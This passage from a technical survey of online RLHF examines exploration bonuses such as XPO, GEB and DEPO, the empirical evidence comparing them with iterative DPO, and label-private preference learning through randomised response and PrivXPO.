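### Starting from imperfect reward models

Developers often have reward models trained for a related task, or in another language. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* shows that the KL penalty gives a simple rule for choosing among them. For any candidate policy π, the average over π⋆'s responses of π⋆(y | x)/π(y | x) is at most about

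1 + e^(2R_max/β) · [J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π)]/β.

A policy with a high value therefore covers the best policy well, so the learner can collect data with whichever candidate scores highest. Without the penalty, a high value doesn't guarantee good coverage, because two deterministic policies can have nearly equal rewards and never produce the same response.

The paper's algorithm, TPO, estimates the value of each candidate's policy and uses the best one to collect some of its data. It has low regret early on if one of the reward models is good. TPO also runs an offline method on the data gathered so far and adds the result as a candidate. As online learning improves, these data cover π⋆ better, and the regret eventually grows like √T with no factor for C_cov or the number of features.

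The √T regime can take a very long time to begin. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the lemma's bound on the coverage ratio is 49 million for a policy only 0.01 below the best. The regime begins only once the average gap falls below about β · e^(−2R_max/β), which takes about 2 × 10^19 rounds if the gap shrinks like 1/√T. Selecting the best available policy is still sensible, but at small β the lemma doesn't explain why it would work. The practical version of TPO compares policies by their win rates, which are easier to estimate than values.

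### Which values of β the bounds cover

The table sets R_max = 1 where a paper does, and leaves out constants and most logarithms.

| Result | Learner and feedback | Objective | Rate | Where the difficulty hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | optimistic, numerical rewards | regret in J_β | (1/β) · d · log T | eluder dimension; a sigmoid factor for comparisons |
| Ji and colleagues | optimistic, K responses, numerical rewards | regret in J_β | (K/β) · log²T, or √(KT) if β < √(K/T) | K, the number of possible responses |
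| *Sharp Analysis* | two stages, comparisons | final gap in J_β | 1/(βε) comparisons | D²/β² comparisons first; e^(R_max) |
| Wu and colleagues | greedy, comparisons | regret in J_β | d · log T | e^(1/β) or more |
| Lee and colleagues | greedy with an exploration policy, general preferences | regret against the strongest opponent | log²T/β or √T | 1/C_min, d⁴, slope of the sigmoid |
| Kang | greedy, comparisons | top response only | constant | e^(8B/β), margin, coverage by π_ref |
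| *Coverage Improvement* | on-policy batches, comparisons | distance from π⋆ | log(1/ε) batches | batch size C(R)/λ, with C(R) up to e^(2R); e^(4βR) |
| *Imperfect Reward Models* | transfer, comparisons | regret in J_β | √T without C_cov | starting time of order e^(4R_max/β)/β² |

β matters relative to the reward range, since doubling both changes no policy. *Coverage Improvement* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as typical values of β. With R_max = 1, complexity equivalent to ten features, a million reward functions, δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the greedy bound of Wu and colleagues falls below the trivial value T only if β is above about 0.12. With the constant that Ji and colleagues quote, β must be above 0.29. The bound for KL-UCB falls below T at any β above 0.0003, but KL-UCB needs numerical rewards, and its bonus is impractical to compute for a language model.

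The greedy theory is informative mainly when the penalty is strong, where e^(1/β) limits both the regret and how far the model can move from π_ref. For typical settings of β, the two-stage and coverage-improvement results are more useful, provided that π_ref writes good responses often enough for them to appear many times in the first batch. Otherwise, the learner needs optimism or some other source of unusual responses. The √T bound for XPO still applies when β is close to zero.

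## Whether exploration terms help in trained language models

An exploration term can help produce unusual responses only if it favours them over familiar ones. In October 2025, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* argued that a common kind of term has no effect or even favours familiar responses. The argument is correct for the formula it analyses, but XPO uses a different one. Experiments so far provide only weak evidence on the separate question of whether exploration terms improve real models.

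### The objection of October 2025

The paper starts from its own definition of optimism. Let B be a bonus, a quantity that the learner tries to make large while it fits the labels, and let π_s be the combined policy that produced the data so far. B is optimistic if, for every prompt and response,

∂²B / ∂π(y | x) ∂π_s(y | x) < 0.

The incentive to make a response more likely must therefore be stronger for responses the learner has rarely generated. Nobody can compute π_s for a language model, so the paper uses π_ref instead.

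The bonus under attack is B(r) = max_π J_β(π, r), the highest objective any policy could reach if r were the true reward. VPO and SELM both start from this idea. Under the KL penalty, the paper argues, it has no effect:

1. For a given reward r, the best policy reaches B(r) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] on each prompt.
2. The learner will use the policy π that is optimal for r. DPO's change of variables turns the reward into β log(π/π_ref), leaving out the offset that depends only on the prompt.
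3. Substituting this gives B = β log E_ref[π/π_ref]. The average inside the logarithm is just the sum of π's probabilities, which is 1, so B is zero for every policy.
4. A term with the same value for every policy can't change which policy the learner picks.

The paper then replaces the KL penalty with an α-divergence. This family includes the usual KL divergence (α = 1), the Hellinger distance (α = ½) and the forward KL divergence (α = 0), which swaps the roles of π and π_ref. The same substitution gives a bonus whose slope in π(y | x) is (π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x))^(1−α). For α below 1, this slope is larger for responses that π_ref favours, so the bonus pulls the learner back towards π_ref. Under forward KL, the learner maximises E_ref[log π], which XPO pushes down.

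Another theorem extends the failure to other divergences. It states that the bonus is largest when π equals π_ref, but its proof shows only that π_ref is a stationary point. For Pearson's χ² divergence, one of the paper's examples, that point is a minimum, so the bonus pushes the policy away from π_ref.

### Why it doesn't reach XPO

The raw bonus B depends on the offset dropped in step 2. In the running example (β = 0.1, and the good response has probability 1% under π_ref), rewards of 1 and 0 give B = 0.54, rewards of 11 and 10 give B = 10.54, and rewards of 0.46 and −0.54 give B = 0. All three pairs imply the same label probabilities and the same optimal policy. The raw bonus therefore reflects an arbitrary choice of reward level, and step 2 sets that level so that the bonus is zero.

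VPO fixes the reward level by setting its calibration policy's average reward to zero, and SELM does so by measuring rewards relative to π_ref's responses. If VPO's calibration policy is π_ref, both choices turn the bonus into XPO's term. The proof therefore covers the raw bonus but not the losses that VPO and SELM minimise. The paper partly acknowledges this by calling those losses effective adaptations. It also criticises VPO's code for averaging over rejected responses, whose mean reward needn't be zero, but shifting the rewards for each prompt can give any distribution a mean of zero.

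XPO does not use the raw bonus. Its proof starts from an exact equality for the gap in J_β, where the exploration term measures the implied improvement over π_ref, and no step maximises over rewards. *General Exploratory Bonus* lists XPO's term among those that meet its definition, because the incentive to raise π(y | x) is −π_ref/π, which falls as π_ref rises. The objection does not contradict XPO's theorem. Some of the confusion may come from the SE-POPO paper, where Chen and colleagues describe VPO, SELM and XPO together as maximising the raw bonus.

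According to the October paper, the earlier fixes work only for the KL penalty. But a baseline repairs the other cases too. Suppose the penalty is β · E_ref[f(w)], where w = π/π_ref and f is convex with f(1) = 0. Setting the average reference reward to zero turns the bonus into

β · E_ref[(w − 1) · f′(w) − f(w)].

Convexity makes this non-negative, and it is zero when π = π_ref, so maximising it moves the policy away from the reference model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) instead adds a confidence bonus directly to the fitted reward, extending earlier designs for the KL penalty to other divergences.

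Meeting the paper's definition also does not guarantee good exploration. The definition uses π_ref in place of the data, so it ignores which responses labellers have already compared, and the paper proves no regret bound.

### The proposed repair

The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) lets the reward inside the maximum depend on π_ref, so that it can offset the pull of the penalty. After simplification, the bonus is

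B = β · E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)],

where u can be any function of π(y | x) that decreases as π(y | x) rises and stays above α. Under the KL penalty this is β · E_ref[u], up to a constant, and u = 1 − log π gives XPO's term.

The paper tests three other choices, based on −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). The third is similar to −log π, because its slope is always between half and all of the slope of −log π. The other two have extreme gradients on whole responses. If each of 100 tokens has probability ½, the response has probability of about 10^(−30), so −π has almost no gradient and 1/π has an enormous one. In one experiment, the exploration weights ranged from 0.000005 to 50, which couldn't compensate for factors of that size. The code presumably rescales the probability, perhaps by averaging over tokens.

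### Making the term depend on past comparisons

DEPO, the method that *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced in May 2026, tries to distinguish responses that labellers have compared often from those they haven't. It represents each response by the starting model's last-layer activations, averaged over tokens and projected to 512 numbers. For a pair of responses, let ψ be the difference between their representations, and let V be λI plus the sum of ψψᵀ over all past pairs, where λ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new pair is

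b = c · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

which is nearly the same measure that APO uses. POPO's exploration term is the win rate that a policy predicts for itself against the sampler. DEPO adds b inside the sigmoid:

γ · E[σ(f_π(x, y, y′) + b(x, y, y′))].

The proof requires b to exceed the error in the fitted reward difference. The optimistic win rate of the best policy is then never below its true win rate, so the learner can overlook an improvement only to the extent that the log loss permits. What remains is at most half the sum of the uncertainties b, which shrink as V grows. For N candidate reward functions, d features and reward weights of length at most S, the preference regret is of order

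√T · log(N/δ) + e^(O(S)) · √d · (√(T/v) + 1/v²),

up to logarithmic factors, if every round's pairs vary by at least v in every feature direction. Without that condition, the second term is e^(O(S)) · d√T.

Apart from logarithms, the data-dependent bound, which involves v, is never better than the general one, though the paper presents it as an improvement for tasks with diverse data. The paper assumes that ψ has length at most 1, so the variation across all d directions adds up to at most 1, and v can't exceed 1/d. Then √(dT/v) is at least d√T.

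The algorithm that the paper trains differs from the one it analyses. To avoid drawing new responses from π during the optimisation, it evaluates

σ(β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) + b)

on past responses y′ from the sampler. For a past pair, b is a fixed number. It can no longer reward the policy for moving towards untested responses, and it affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid, which changes that pair's weight in the gradient by a factor of at most e^b. The paper scales b so that its median is about 0.02. For a typical pair, the past data therefore change the gradient of the exploration term by no more than 2%. This scaling also stops b from shrinking as comparisons accumulate, which the proof needs. (The log-ratio has a plus sign in print, which would reward the policy for repeating the sampler's responses. POPO's version has a minus sign.)

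### Results after three iterations

Four papers compare exploration terms with iterative DPO in almost the same setup. They start from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, train for three iterations, and label responses with a learned preference or reward model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are public chat benchmarks that use a strong language model as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for response length. On held-out prompts, the score is the win rate against the starting model.

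| Paper | Test | Iterative DPO | XPO | New method | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.33 | 29.35 | – | seeds can move results by 3 to 4 points |
| Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | – | same warning |
| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 | none |
| Chen and colleagues | held-out prompts | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 | none |
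| *General Exploratory Bonus* | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.72 | – | 24.90 to 28.27 | none |
| *General Exploratory Bonus* | held-out prompts | 73.11 | 72.40 | 74.34 to 74.98 | about ±1 over five runs, except for XPO |
| *Data-dependent Exploration* | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.14 | 38.23 | 41.56 | ±0.6 to 0.7, number of runs not given |
| *Data-dependent Exploration* | held-out prompts | 72.5 | 72.9 | 74.1 | ±0.5 to 0.7, number of runs not given |

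Iterative DPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores range from 25.72 to 36.14 across papers, even with the same starting model. The choice of labeller and other training details evidently matter more than the exploration term, which adds at most 5.4 points to DPO's score within any one paper.

In the original XPO experiment from 2024, XPO beat DPO by 2.0 points on one benchmark and 2.3 on the other, but Xie and colleagues warn that the random seed alone can cause larger differences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, XPO scored 75.97, DPO 72.93 and the starting model 73.46. A cruder form of exploration did about as well on the chat benchmarks. An earlier model, trained by generating eight responses per prompt and comparing the best with the worst, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, though it required generating four times as many responses.

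SE-POPO leads DPO by 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 1 point on held-out prompts judged by the same reward model that labelled the training data. SE-POPO and XPO both produce responses about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the exploration term, which lowers the log-probability of responses and so favors longer ones. They trained with the version of the term that needs only the sampler's responses, and suspect that the full version would lengthen responses less.

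The GEB experiments are the only ones with a stated number of repeated runs. Over five runs on Llama, DPO's held-out win rate averaged 72.89%, and the three GEB terms averaged between 73.90% and 74.55%. On Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, DPO averaged 77.49% and the GEB terms between 79.60% and 80.60%. Across both models and three kinds of penalty, 13 of 18 comparisons with DPO had p-values below 0.05. This is the best evidence that an exploration term can beat plain DPO on a chat task, though the gains are only 1 to 3 points under the KL penalty.

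The paper's results are poor evidence that GEB beats XPO, because the XPO runs weren't repeated. In single runs on Llama, the arctanh version of GEB scored 74.98 and XPO scored 72.40, although their exploration terms have nearly the same gradient. On Mistral, both scored 79.71. The paper reported GEB's best result from several exploration weights, so tuning or chance could easily explain the difference on Llama.

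The paper also reports results for models trained with the raw bonus, which it criticises on theoretical grounds. Under the KL penalty, training with this bonus is the same as DPO. Under the other two penalties, the bonus lowered the win rate in three of four cases, by up to 3.6 points, which fits the theory.

A mathematics experiment in the paper is closer to the situation theorists designed exploration terms for. The experiment started with 17,000 problems, excluded about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained that model on the rest, with a program checking the answers. The next table shows the percentage of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

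| Test | DPO | Three GEB terms |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.80 | 92.80 to 93.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59 to 65.78 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23 to 29.48 |

The gains of 7 to 8 points on OlympiadBench are larger than any gain on held-out chat prompts. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the gain is about two more problems solved. Every training pair needed one correct and one wrong response, so the experiment shows better use of rare correct responses but doesn't show that the model discovered solutions it would never have sampled.

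DEPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of the methods compared, but the DEPO paper's baselines are not an independent replication of Chen and colleagues' results. Its AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, XPO and POPO are within 0.04 points of theirs, far closer than separately trained models should be if the stated spreads are right. The paper's results also vary in ways that those spreads don't explain. DEPO should behave much like DPO at a tenth of the usual exploration weight, yet its average reward on held-out prompts was −3.89, compared with −2.36 for DPO and −1.94 for DEPO at full weight.

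On LiveCodeBench, where labels come from running programs on test cases, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62.5% of easy problems when trained with DEPO, compared with 57.6% with DPO and 58.4% with XPO. On hard problems, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other (9.7%, 8.7% and 9.4%). The paper does not report the spread of these figures. The uncertainty b hardly affects the training objective as printed, so it is unclear what produced the gain on easy problems.

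### What these experiments can detect

In all four setups, the starting model writes every response for the first iteration, regardless of the loss. Any difference at the end of that iteration must therefore come from the exploration term's direct effect on the fit, not from better exploration. For SE-POPO on AlpacaEval prompts, with the training labeller as judge, the lead over DPO was 1.9 points after the first iteration and 1.1 after the third, so exploration can't explain it. On held-out prompts, the lead grew from 0.1 to 1.0, and in Xie and colleagues' experiment XPO started 1.1 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 before finishing ahead. These last two patterns are consistent with a benefit from exploration, though single runs are limited evidence. Training plain DPO on the responses collected by an exploring learner would separate the two effects.

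With three iterations, the learner can use earlier feedback to collect new data only twice. XPO's theorem allows large batches, but its bound is uninformative for so few updates. The theorem also assumes exact minimisation, while the experiments take a limited number of gradient steps, and the exploration term's gradient can be tiny for the responses that matter most. Finally, the theorem requires one response in every pair to come from π_ref. The main experiments leave this out because the current policy nearly always beats the reference model, so the labels provide little information. When Chen and colleagues included reference responses in iterative DPO, the final win rate fell from 91.24% to 89.44%.

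The theory's central prediction is that passive exploration gets exponentially worse as β falls, while XPO doesn't. None of the results above compares DPO with XPO across several values of β. DEPO's final win rate on AlpacaEval prompts stays between 92.1% and 92.8% as β goes from 0.1 to 0.01, but there are no DPO runs at the same settings to show whether exploration helped.

None of the four papers measures regret or C_cov. The closest attempt is a count of the feature directions that DEPO's comparisons cover, but its figures contradict each other. The paper with this count reports an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. It also reports that the top ten directions account for 59% of the variation for DEPO and 69% for DPO, which, by the paper's formula, limits the effective dimension to less than 6% of the 512 available dimensions.

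Measured diversity also changes little in the GEB experiments. The models generate more responses that have low probability under π_ref, but the share of distinct word sequences rises by less than 2% relative to DPO.

### Exploring through the choice of responses

Some recent methods don't rely on a term in the loss for exploration. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study preferences that may be circular, where the aim is a policy that no opponent can beat. They prove that a standard iterative method, much like online DPO, can stay a constant distance from this goal until the number of comparisons is exponential in 1/β. Their method trains a separate explorer policy to write responses that expose gaps in what the learner has learned. The loss also has a likelihood term, but its sign is the opposite of XPO's. It raises the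 likelihood of the learner's own recent responses, which keeps the updates stable. With the same amount of compute, a practical version trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently beat the baselines they tested.

Experiments that update the model more often come closer to the many-round setting studied in theory. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after every 64 comparisons, which allows more than 3,000 updates over 200,000 prompts. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulates the human choices with Bradley-Terry noise. The learner keeps an ensemble of reward estimates and uses their disagreement to decide which responses to compare. It matches offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000.

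That tenfold saving is much larger than any reported for an exploration term, but it compares the whole system with offline training. The system also benefits from frequent updates and from a small positive constant added to every training signal, without which performance eventually collapses. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model, as DPO and XPO do. Their best version improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of their online method with a reward model.

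## Learning from privately randomised labels

In every algorithm described so far, the learner sees each label exactly as the person gave it. Some people have good reason to object, because their labels can reveal private information. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the example of investment advisers, who reveal their strategies and risk preferences when they compare a model's recommendations. Weng and colleagues add that preferences can reveal a person's values.

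One way to protect privacy is for each person to randomise their label before it leaves their device. Many of the labels the learner receives are then wrong, but the error rate is known, so the learner can correct for the errors on average.

### Randomised response

The technique comes from a 1965 paper by Warner on survey questions that people tend to evade. Let w be the true label, +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is. The person reports

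w̃ = w with probability σ(ε) = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and w̃ = −w otherwise.

The mechanism flips 37.8% of labels at ε = 0.5, 26.9% at ε = 1 and 4.7% at ε = 3. Setting ε = 0.5 is equivalent to reporting the true label 24.5% of the time and the result of a fair coin toss the rest of the time.

Randomised response satisfies ε-label local differential privacy (ε-LDP). This means that, for any reported label v and any two true labels w and w′,

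P(report v | w) ≤ e^ε · P(report v | w′).

Seeing the report changes an observer's odds on someone's true label by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the observer already knows about that person. At ε = 0.5 this factor is 1.65, so an observer who starts at 50% can become at most 62% sure. At ε = 5 the factor is 148 and the observer can become 99.3% sure, so the guarantee provides hardly any privacy.

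For binary labels, no ε-LDP mechanism is more informative than randomised response. Weng and colleagues point out that any such mechanism is equivalent to randomised response followed by a draw from one of two fixed distributions, and the extra draw can't add information about the label.

Labels with more than two possible values can be randomised in different ways. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2024), people who pick the best of K responses report their true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), which is 48% for four responses at ε = 1. This method makes all wrong answers equally likely, so on a rating scale a 4 is as likely to become a 1 as a 5. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) compares this method with the exponential mechanism, which is more likely to output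 ratings that more respondents gave.

### What the guarantee leaves exposed

The privacy guarantee covers only the label. The learner sees the prompt and both responses in full. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by noting that prompts usually come from datasets that are already public. That is reasonable for paid annotators, but less so for the private version of XPO, where users send their own questions. A question about bankruptcy may reveal more than the choice between two answers to it. The true choice can also leak, for example if the user continues the conversation from the answer they preferred.

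*SquareχPO* (2025) also studies a central model of privacy, which protects the prompt and responses along with the label. The learner collects the raw data, so people have to trust it, and the guarantee is only that the trained policy will not depend much on any one person's contribution.

The local guarantee also weakens when one person gives many labels. If each of m labels is randomised separately with parameter ε, the reports together can change an observer's odds by a factor of up to e^(mε). For example, if someone always prefers the cautious investment and ε = 0.5, the majority of 101 reports from that person will match this preference more than 99% of the time.

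To keep each person's total at ε across m labels, each label must use ε/m. With ten labels and a total of ε = 1, each label has a 47.5% chance of being flipped. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of people, the error bound grows like √m, so asking everyone for more labels makes the estimate worse. At a total of ε = 1, a second label per person raises the bound by a third, so the learner would do better to discard it. Their own method averages each person's gradients and adds noise to the training updates. Its error bound falls as m grows, but the learner has to see the true labels.

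### Three losses on the same pair

In the running example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the good response wins 73.1% of comparisons under the true labels and 55.7% under labels randomised at ε = 0.5.

A learner that ignores the randomisation and minimises ordinary log loss will fit the reported win rate of 55.7%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.23. The fitted policy produces the good response 8.9% of the time, compared with 99.6% for π⋆. Its J_β is 0.46 below the optimum, and more labels don't reduce this gap. The bias is worse when the true reward difference is larger. No response can win more than 62.2% of reported comparisons, so the fitted difference can't exceed ε, even if the true difference is 10.

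Ray Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss. Their de-biased loss for a reported label w̃ is

σ(ε) · (log loss if the label is w̃) − (1 − σ(ε)) · (log loss if the label is −w̃).

Averaged over the random flip, the de-biased loss equals (2σ(ε) − 1) times the log loss on the true label, so both have the same minimiser. The log loss of a pair is log(1 + e^f) − u·f, where f is the policy's predicted reward difference and u is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Up to a constant factor, the de-biased loss replaces these values of u with 2.54 and −1.54 when ε = 0.5. A true win then counts as 2.54 with probability 62.2% and as −1.54 with probability 37.8%, which averages to 1, the value of u for a win. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) writes the loss in this form and uses it for offline training.

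The third loss leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. If a policy gives the reported winner a probability P of truly winning, the probability of that report is

(2σ(ε) − 1)P + 1 − σ(ε).

The private likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of this number. It is plain maximum likelihood for the data the learner actually has.

The table shows the average of each loss at ε = 0.5, with the de-biased loss divided by 2σ(ε) − 1.

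| How often the policy writes the good response | Predicted chance that it wins | Ordinary log loss on reports | De-biased loss | Private likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (π_ref) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.6931 |
| 8.9% | 56% | 0.687 | 0.647 | 0.6904 |
| 99.6% (π⋆) | 73% | 0.757 | 0.582 | 0.6867 |
| all but once in 10^11 | 95% | 1.379 | 0.855 | 0.6928 |

Both corrected losses are lowest at π⋆, and they need similar numbers of comparisons to distinguish it from π_ref. With randomised labels, the average difference in loss between the two policies equals its standard error after 334 comparisons under the de-biased loss and 310 under the private likelihood. With true labels, this takes 16 comparisons. The difference is much larger under the de-biased loss (0.111, compared with 0.0064 under the private likelihood), but that loss uses labels of 2.54 and −1.54, which are far noisier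 than labels of 1 and 0.

At ε = 0.5, if one response happens to get more than 62.2% of the reported wins, the de-biased loss falls without limit as the predicted difference grows, so the learner needs a firm bound on the policies it considers. The private likelihood loss stays between 0.47 and 0.97, but it corrects confident mistakes slowly. If a policy predicts a difference of 10 and the reported label contradicts it, the slope of the private likelihood loss is about 0.00003, while that of the de-biased loss, scaled as in the table, is 2.54.

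*PROPS* (2025) handles the noise in stages. It splits the data into two parts, trains a model on the randomised labels from the first, and then combines that model's predictions with the randomised labels from the second.

### Why the 2024 analysis rejected the likelihood

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried the private likelihood before they designed the de-biased loss. They assumed that the reward is linear in d known features, with a feature vector of norm at most L and a weight vector of norm at most B. For the private likelihood, they could bound the error only when ε > 2LB, which rules out strong privacy unless the rewards span a very narrow range.

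The restriction comes from the curvature of the loss. Their proof needs the loss on every single label to curve upwards as a function of f. For a reported win, the curvature is

σ′(f) − σ′(f + ε),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. It is negative whenever f < −ε/2, which means that the model expects the reported winner to be worse by more than ε/2. To rule this out, ε must be more than twice the largest possible reward difference. (By this argument, the threshold should be 4LB, because a difference between two feature vectors can have length 2L.) With rewards between 0 and 1, the proof works only for ε above 2, where the mechanism flips fewer than 12% of labels.

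The de-biased loss avoids the problem because the label multiplies only f itself, and a linear term has no curvature. As Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show, what remains is (2σ(ε) − 1)σ′(f) for either label, which is positive at every ε. The error is then of order c(ε) · √(d/n) after n comparisons, where

c(ε) = 1/(2σ(ε) − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

times a factor that depends on the reward range. This nearly matches their lower bound for any local mechanism.

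The 2024 paper also argues intuitively that the likelihood is ill-suited to the problem because randomisation compresses log-odds, from 1 to 0.23 in the running example. This argument is weak, because the compression is a property of the reported labels and the private likelihood models it correctly. The paper's simulations didn't include the likelihood. It therefore showed that one method of proof fails at small ε, but it didn't show that the estimator fails there.

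### The private log-loss lemma

Weng and colleagues settled the matter in 2026 with a proof that never uses curvature. Let P_π be the probability that policy π gives to a win for the first response in a pair, and let L̃(π) be the private likelihood loss summed over the reports so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in a finite class that contains π⋆ satisfies, up to a constant,

Σ_i E_i[(P_π − P_π⋆)²] ≲ c(ε)² · (L̃(π) − L̃(π⋆) + log(|Π|/δ)).

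The proof takes three steps:

1. The reported labels are themselves random labels with known probabilities, and π⋆ predicts those probabilities exactly. The log-loss guarantee for true labels therefore applies to the reports without any change. It bounds the summed squared Hellinger distance between the report probabilities under π and π⋆ by L̃(π) − L̃(π⋆) + 2 log(|Π|/δ).
2. The squared Hellinger distance is at least the squared difference in probability.
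3. Randomisation turns P into (2σ(ε) − 1)P + 1 − σ(ε). The constant cancels when one policy's probability is subtracted from another's, so the flip shrinks every difference by a factor of c(ε). The squared error in true win probability is c(ε)² times the squared error in report probability.

If the learner minimises L̃, the total squared error is at most of order c(ε)² · log(|Π|/δ). With a million policies, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 true labels, the earlier guarantee bounds the root-mean-square error in win probability at about 6 percentage points. With the same number of randomised labels at ε = 0.5, the bound is still about 6 points for the probabilities of the reported labels, but rises to about 25 points for those of the true labels.

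Like the original guarantee, the first step allows the learner to choose each pair based on earlier reports. It requires each random flip to be independent of everything before it. If someone's device randomised a label once and reused the result for similar questions, the reports would no longer follow the assumed probabilities given the history.

With true labels, the second step loses information on lopsided pairs, where the Hellinger distance is much larger than the squared difference. Randomising the labels already removes most of that information, since raising a response's true win rate from 99% to 99.9% raises its reported win rate only from 62.0% to 62.2%. The sharper analysis of XPO reduced the dependence on the reward range from e^(4R_max) to e^(R_max) partly by keeping the Hellinger distance. With randomised labels at a fixed ε, the same approach would reduce it only to e^(2R_max).

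In experiments too, the choice between corrected losses made little difference. Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,697 financial questions, each with a high-risk and a low-risk answer, and trained GPT-2 Large offline to prefer the low-risk ones at ε = 0.5. The private likelihood, de-biased and square losses had win rates between 63.8% and 65.8%, with standard deviations of up to 5.6 points across five runs. In their experiment on safety comparisons, the de-biased loss reached 62.0%, within about half a point of the other two. Neither experiment included ordinary log loss on the flipped labels, so they don't show how much the correction helps in practice.

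### PrivXPO

PrivXPO puts the private likelihood into XPO. In round t, the user's side works as follows:

1. The user sends a prompt x_t and receives two responses, y_t from the current policy π_t and ỹ_t from π_ref.
2. The user decides which is better, which gives the true label w_t.
3. Randomised response turns w_t into w̃_t, and only w̃_t goes back to the learner.

The learner then adds the two responses and w̃_t to its data. For each round i so far, let P_i(π) be the probability that policy π gives to the reported winner truly beating the reported loser. The next policy is the one that maximises

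c(ε)² · Σ_i log[(2σ(ε) − 1)P_i(π) + 1 − σ(ε)] − γ · Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i).

The first sum is the log-likelihood of the reports, and the second is XPO's exploration term. After T rounds, PrivXPO returns the iterate with the highest J_β. As ε grows, c(ε) and σ(ε) approach 1 and the algorithm becomes XPO. (Weng and colleagues use one symbol for the log-likelihood in the algorithm and for its negative in the lemma, so the signs in their proof need care. The objective above rewards a good fit, as it should.)

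The weight c(ε)² compensates for how little information a randomised label carries. It is equivalent to using a smaller γ, since dividing the whole objective by c(ε)² would give the same policy. The theorem sets γ to c(ε) times its value in XPO, so at ε = 0.5 the exploration term is about 4 times weaker relative to the unweighted log-likelihood than in XPO. But evidence against a wrong policy accumulates about 17 times more slowly, so exploration still has more influence overall.

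In the earlier illustration of XPO, with γ = 0.01 and three candidate policies, the rare response was better but lost its first comparison by chance, and XPO tried it again in round 20. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.041, PrivXPO tries it again in round 19. However, this initial loss is more likely with PrivXPO, because the better response loses 44% of reported comparisons instead of 27%. If the rare response is worse, PrivXPO keeps testing it in about half of all rounds, compared with 12% for XPO.

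For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, XPO's fitting term is convex but PrivXPO's private likelihood loss isn't, which makes PrivXPO harder to optimise. Using the de-biased loss instead would restore convexity, but Weng and colleagues don't analyse that version. They also report no experiments with PrivXPO.

### The theorem, and the step that changes

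Under the same assumptions as for XPO, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant, PrivXPO satisfies

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≲ c(ε) · (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

This is the XPO bound multiplied by c(ε). Privacy doesn't bring back the exp(1/β) factor of passive exploration.

Most of the XPO proof carries over untouched. Splitting the gap into missed improvement and prediction error involves only policies and rewards, and the potential argument involves only the responses that the learner generates. Labels enter in step 3, where the proof compares π_t with π⋆ on the data so far. Multiplying the log-loss guarantee for the reports by c(ε)² and adding the fact that π_t does at least as well as π⋆ on the PrivXPO objective gives

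Σ_{i<t} E_i[(P_π_t − P_π⋆)²] + γ · Σ_{i<t} [log π_t(ỹ_i | x_i) − log π⋆(ỹ_i | x_i)] ≤ 2c(ε)² · log(|Π|/δ).

The only new factor is the c(ε)² on the right. With ℓ = log(|Π|T/δ), and κ again standing for the cost of inverting the sigmoid, the total over T rounds becomes

regret ≲ γ · T · C_cov · log T/(βκ) + (β/γ) · c(ε)² · ℓ · log T + V_max · √(ℓT).

The first two terms are equal when γ is c(ε) times the XPO value, and each is then c(ε) times as large as before. The last term has no privacy factor because it comes from estimating the missed improvement with a finite sample of responses from π_ref, which does not depend on the labels.

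*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) came before PrivXPO, and Weng and colleagues credit it with faster rates for the regularised objective, both offline and online. They call their own theorem the first sample complexity result for online alignment with label privacy, which is too strong as a general claim. Unlike the earlier result, PrivXPO's theorem uses coverability and holds at the same √T rate for every β.

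### Choosing the final policy

Using validation data to find the best iterate, as Xie and colleagues suggested for XPO, takes more preference labels. According to Weng and colleagues, the privacy guarantee covers policy selection as long as the learner never uses the true labels. Any calculation on the randomised labels is post-processing, which can't reveal more about a true label than its randomised version already does.

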